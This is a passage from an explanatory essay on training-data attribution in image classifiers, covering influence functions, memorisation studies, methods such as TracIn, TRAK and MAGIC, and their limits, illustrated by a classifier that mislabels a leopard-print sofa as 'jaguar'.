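Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured influence by training thousands of networks. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000, each on a random 70 percent of the training photographs, and calculated

influence = share of networks trained with the photograph that label the test photograph correctly − share of networks trained without it that do

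The same formula measures memorisation when the test photograph is the training photograph itself. A high value means that networks usually give the photograph its label only if they have trained on it. About 32 percent of ImageNet's training photographs scored 0.3 or more, including unusual examples of their class as well as mislabelled pictures.

The researchers then looked for memorised photographs that raised the share of correct answers on a test photograph of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found at least one for 1,462 test photographs, or 2.92 percent of the total, and exactly one for 1,298 of these. In most cases, the two photographs looked alike.

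An error can therefore occur partly because one unusual photograph was missing from the training set. But a difference of 15 points might mean that the share of correct answers rises only from 60 to 75 percent, so the classifier would often be right without the photograph and sometimes wrong with it. The researchers also looked only for photographs that helped, so their figures don't show how often a single photograph causes an error.

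In another experiment, on a smaller set of images, Feldman and Zhang kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last one. This completely failed to identify the memorised photographs, which suggests that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. If so, the last layer's weights, which turn the final feature vector into logits, would reveal little about memorisation.

### Can the estimates be trusted?

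The formula for influence functions assumes that training has found the weights with the lowest possible average loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions, as *Under the Influence* (2026) points out. Koh and Liang nevertheless found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a CNN, but it had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch.

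In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi argued that influence functions are fragile in deep networks. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the estimates often predict something different reasonably well. They are closer to the effect of adjusting the finished network to remove a training example's influence while keeping the network's other predictions much the same.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend this argument in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* Even in a model simple enough to calculate the effects exactly, the ranking of training pictures depended on whether they measured the loss, a logit or a margin. They also gave 20 percent of a training set wrong labels and tried to find the mislabelled pictures. When a method called TracIn tracked the loss, 54 percent of the pictures it ranked as most likely to be mislabelled actually were, compared with 83 percent when it tracked a logit. For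 another method, switching from the loss to a logit lowered the figure from 65 to 49 percent.

TRAK, a method from 2023, reduces the computation needed by randomly compressing the gradients and treating the network as a simple linear model. It can still be inaccurate. *Traceprop* (2026) reports that a small version of TRAK scored only 0.029, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the effects of changing the training data.

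Tracing an error back to the training data is difficult partly because the starting weights and the order of the training photographs are random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that earlier methods could therefore predict only how newly trained networks would behave on average. Their method keeps the starting weights and the order fixed, then calculates how counting each training example slightly more or less would carry through every step of training. When they removed a random 1 percent of the photographs from a small CNN's training set, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods.

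This largely answers the complaint about accuracy, but only for training procedures in which small changes to the data have small, regular effects. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard procedures do not meet this condition. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that the validity of such estimates depends on the training procedure. For an old network like CaffeNet, a researcher would also need the original starting weights and the order of the training photographs, which may no longer exist.

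Testing one photograph at a time can miss a cause even if every estimate is exact. If CaffeNet learned to associate rosettes with jaguars from 500 photographs, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. The spots and the floor in network D posed the same problem. Removing all 500 might change a lot, but Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the standard formula can be inaccurate for groups, because removing a group may change the weights too much.

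### When the training data complete the explanation

An explanation of one output can stop at the weights, provided that someone has checked the label. It has to go further if we also want to know why the weights are as they are. Suppose a trace showed that activations for rosettes supplied most of the margin by which the sofa was classified as "jaguar". The trace wouldn't explain why rosettes count so heavily towards that class. If nearly every training photograph with rosettes showed a big cat, that would complete the explanation.

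The two kinds of evidence can also be checked against each other. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites a study of a small transformer that had learned two arithmetic tasks, in which influence reflected which examples relied on the same circuit. If the trace of the sofa is right, the training photographs that most affected the margin should activate many of the same rosette-sensitive maps. If they are photographs of living rooms that don't activate those maps, either the trace or the influence estimates are probably incomplete.

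Facts about the training data can't replace the trace. Network A relied on the print and network B relied on the outline and background, but both could have been trained without any leopard-print sofas. Knowing that the training set had none therefore doesn't tell us which features produced the label in either network.

The training data may not fully explain the weights either. Suppose we trained ten copies of CaffeNet on the same photographs from different starting weights. If nine labelled the sofa "jaguar", the data and the network's design would account for most of the error. If only two did, the photographs alone could not explain why those two differed from the other eight. We could still retrain one of the two from its original starting weights, keeping the photographs in the same order but leaving out certain ones of jaguars. If it then labelled the sofa "studio couch", the omitted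 photographs would be part of the reason for its original error, even though the other eight copies trained on them and labelled the sofa correctly.
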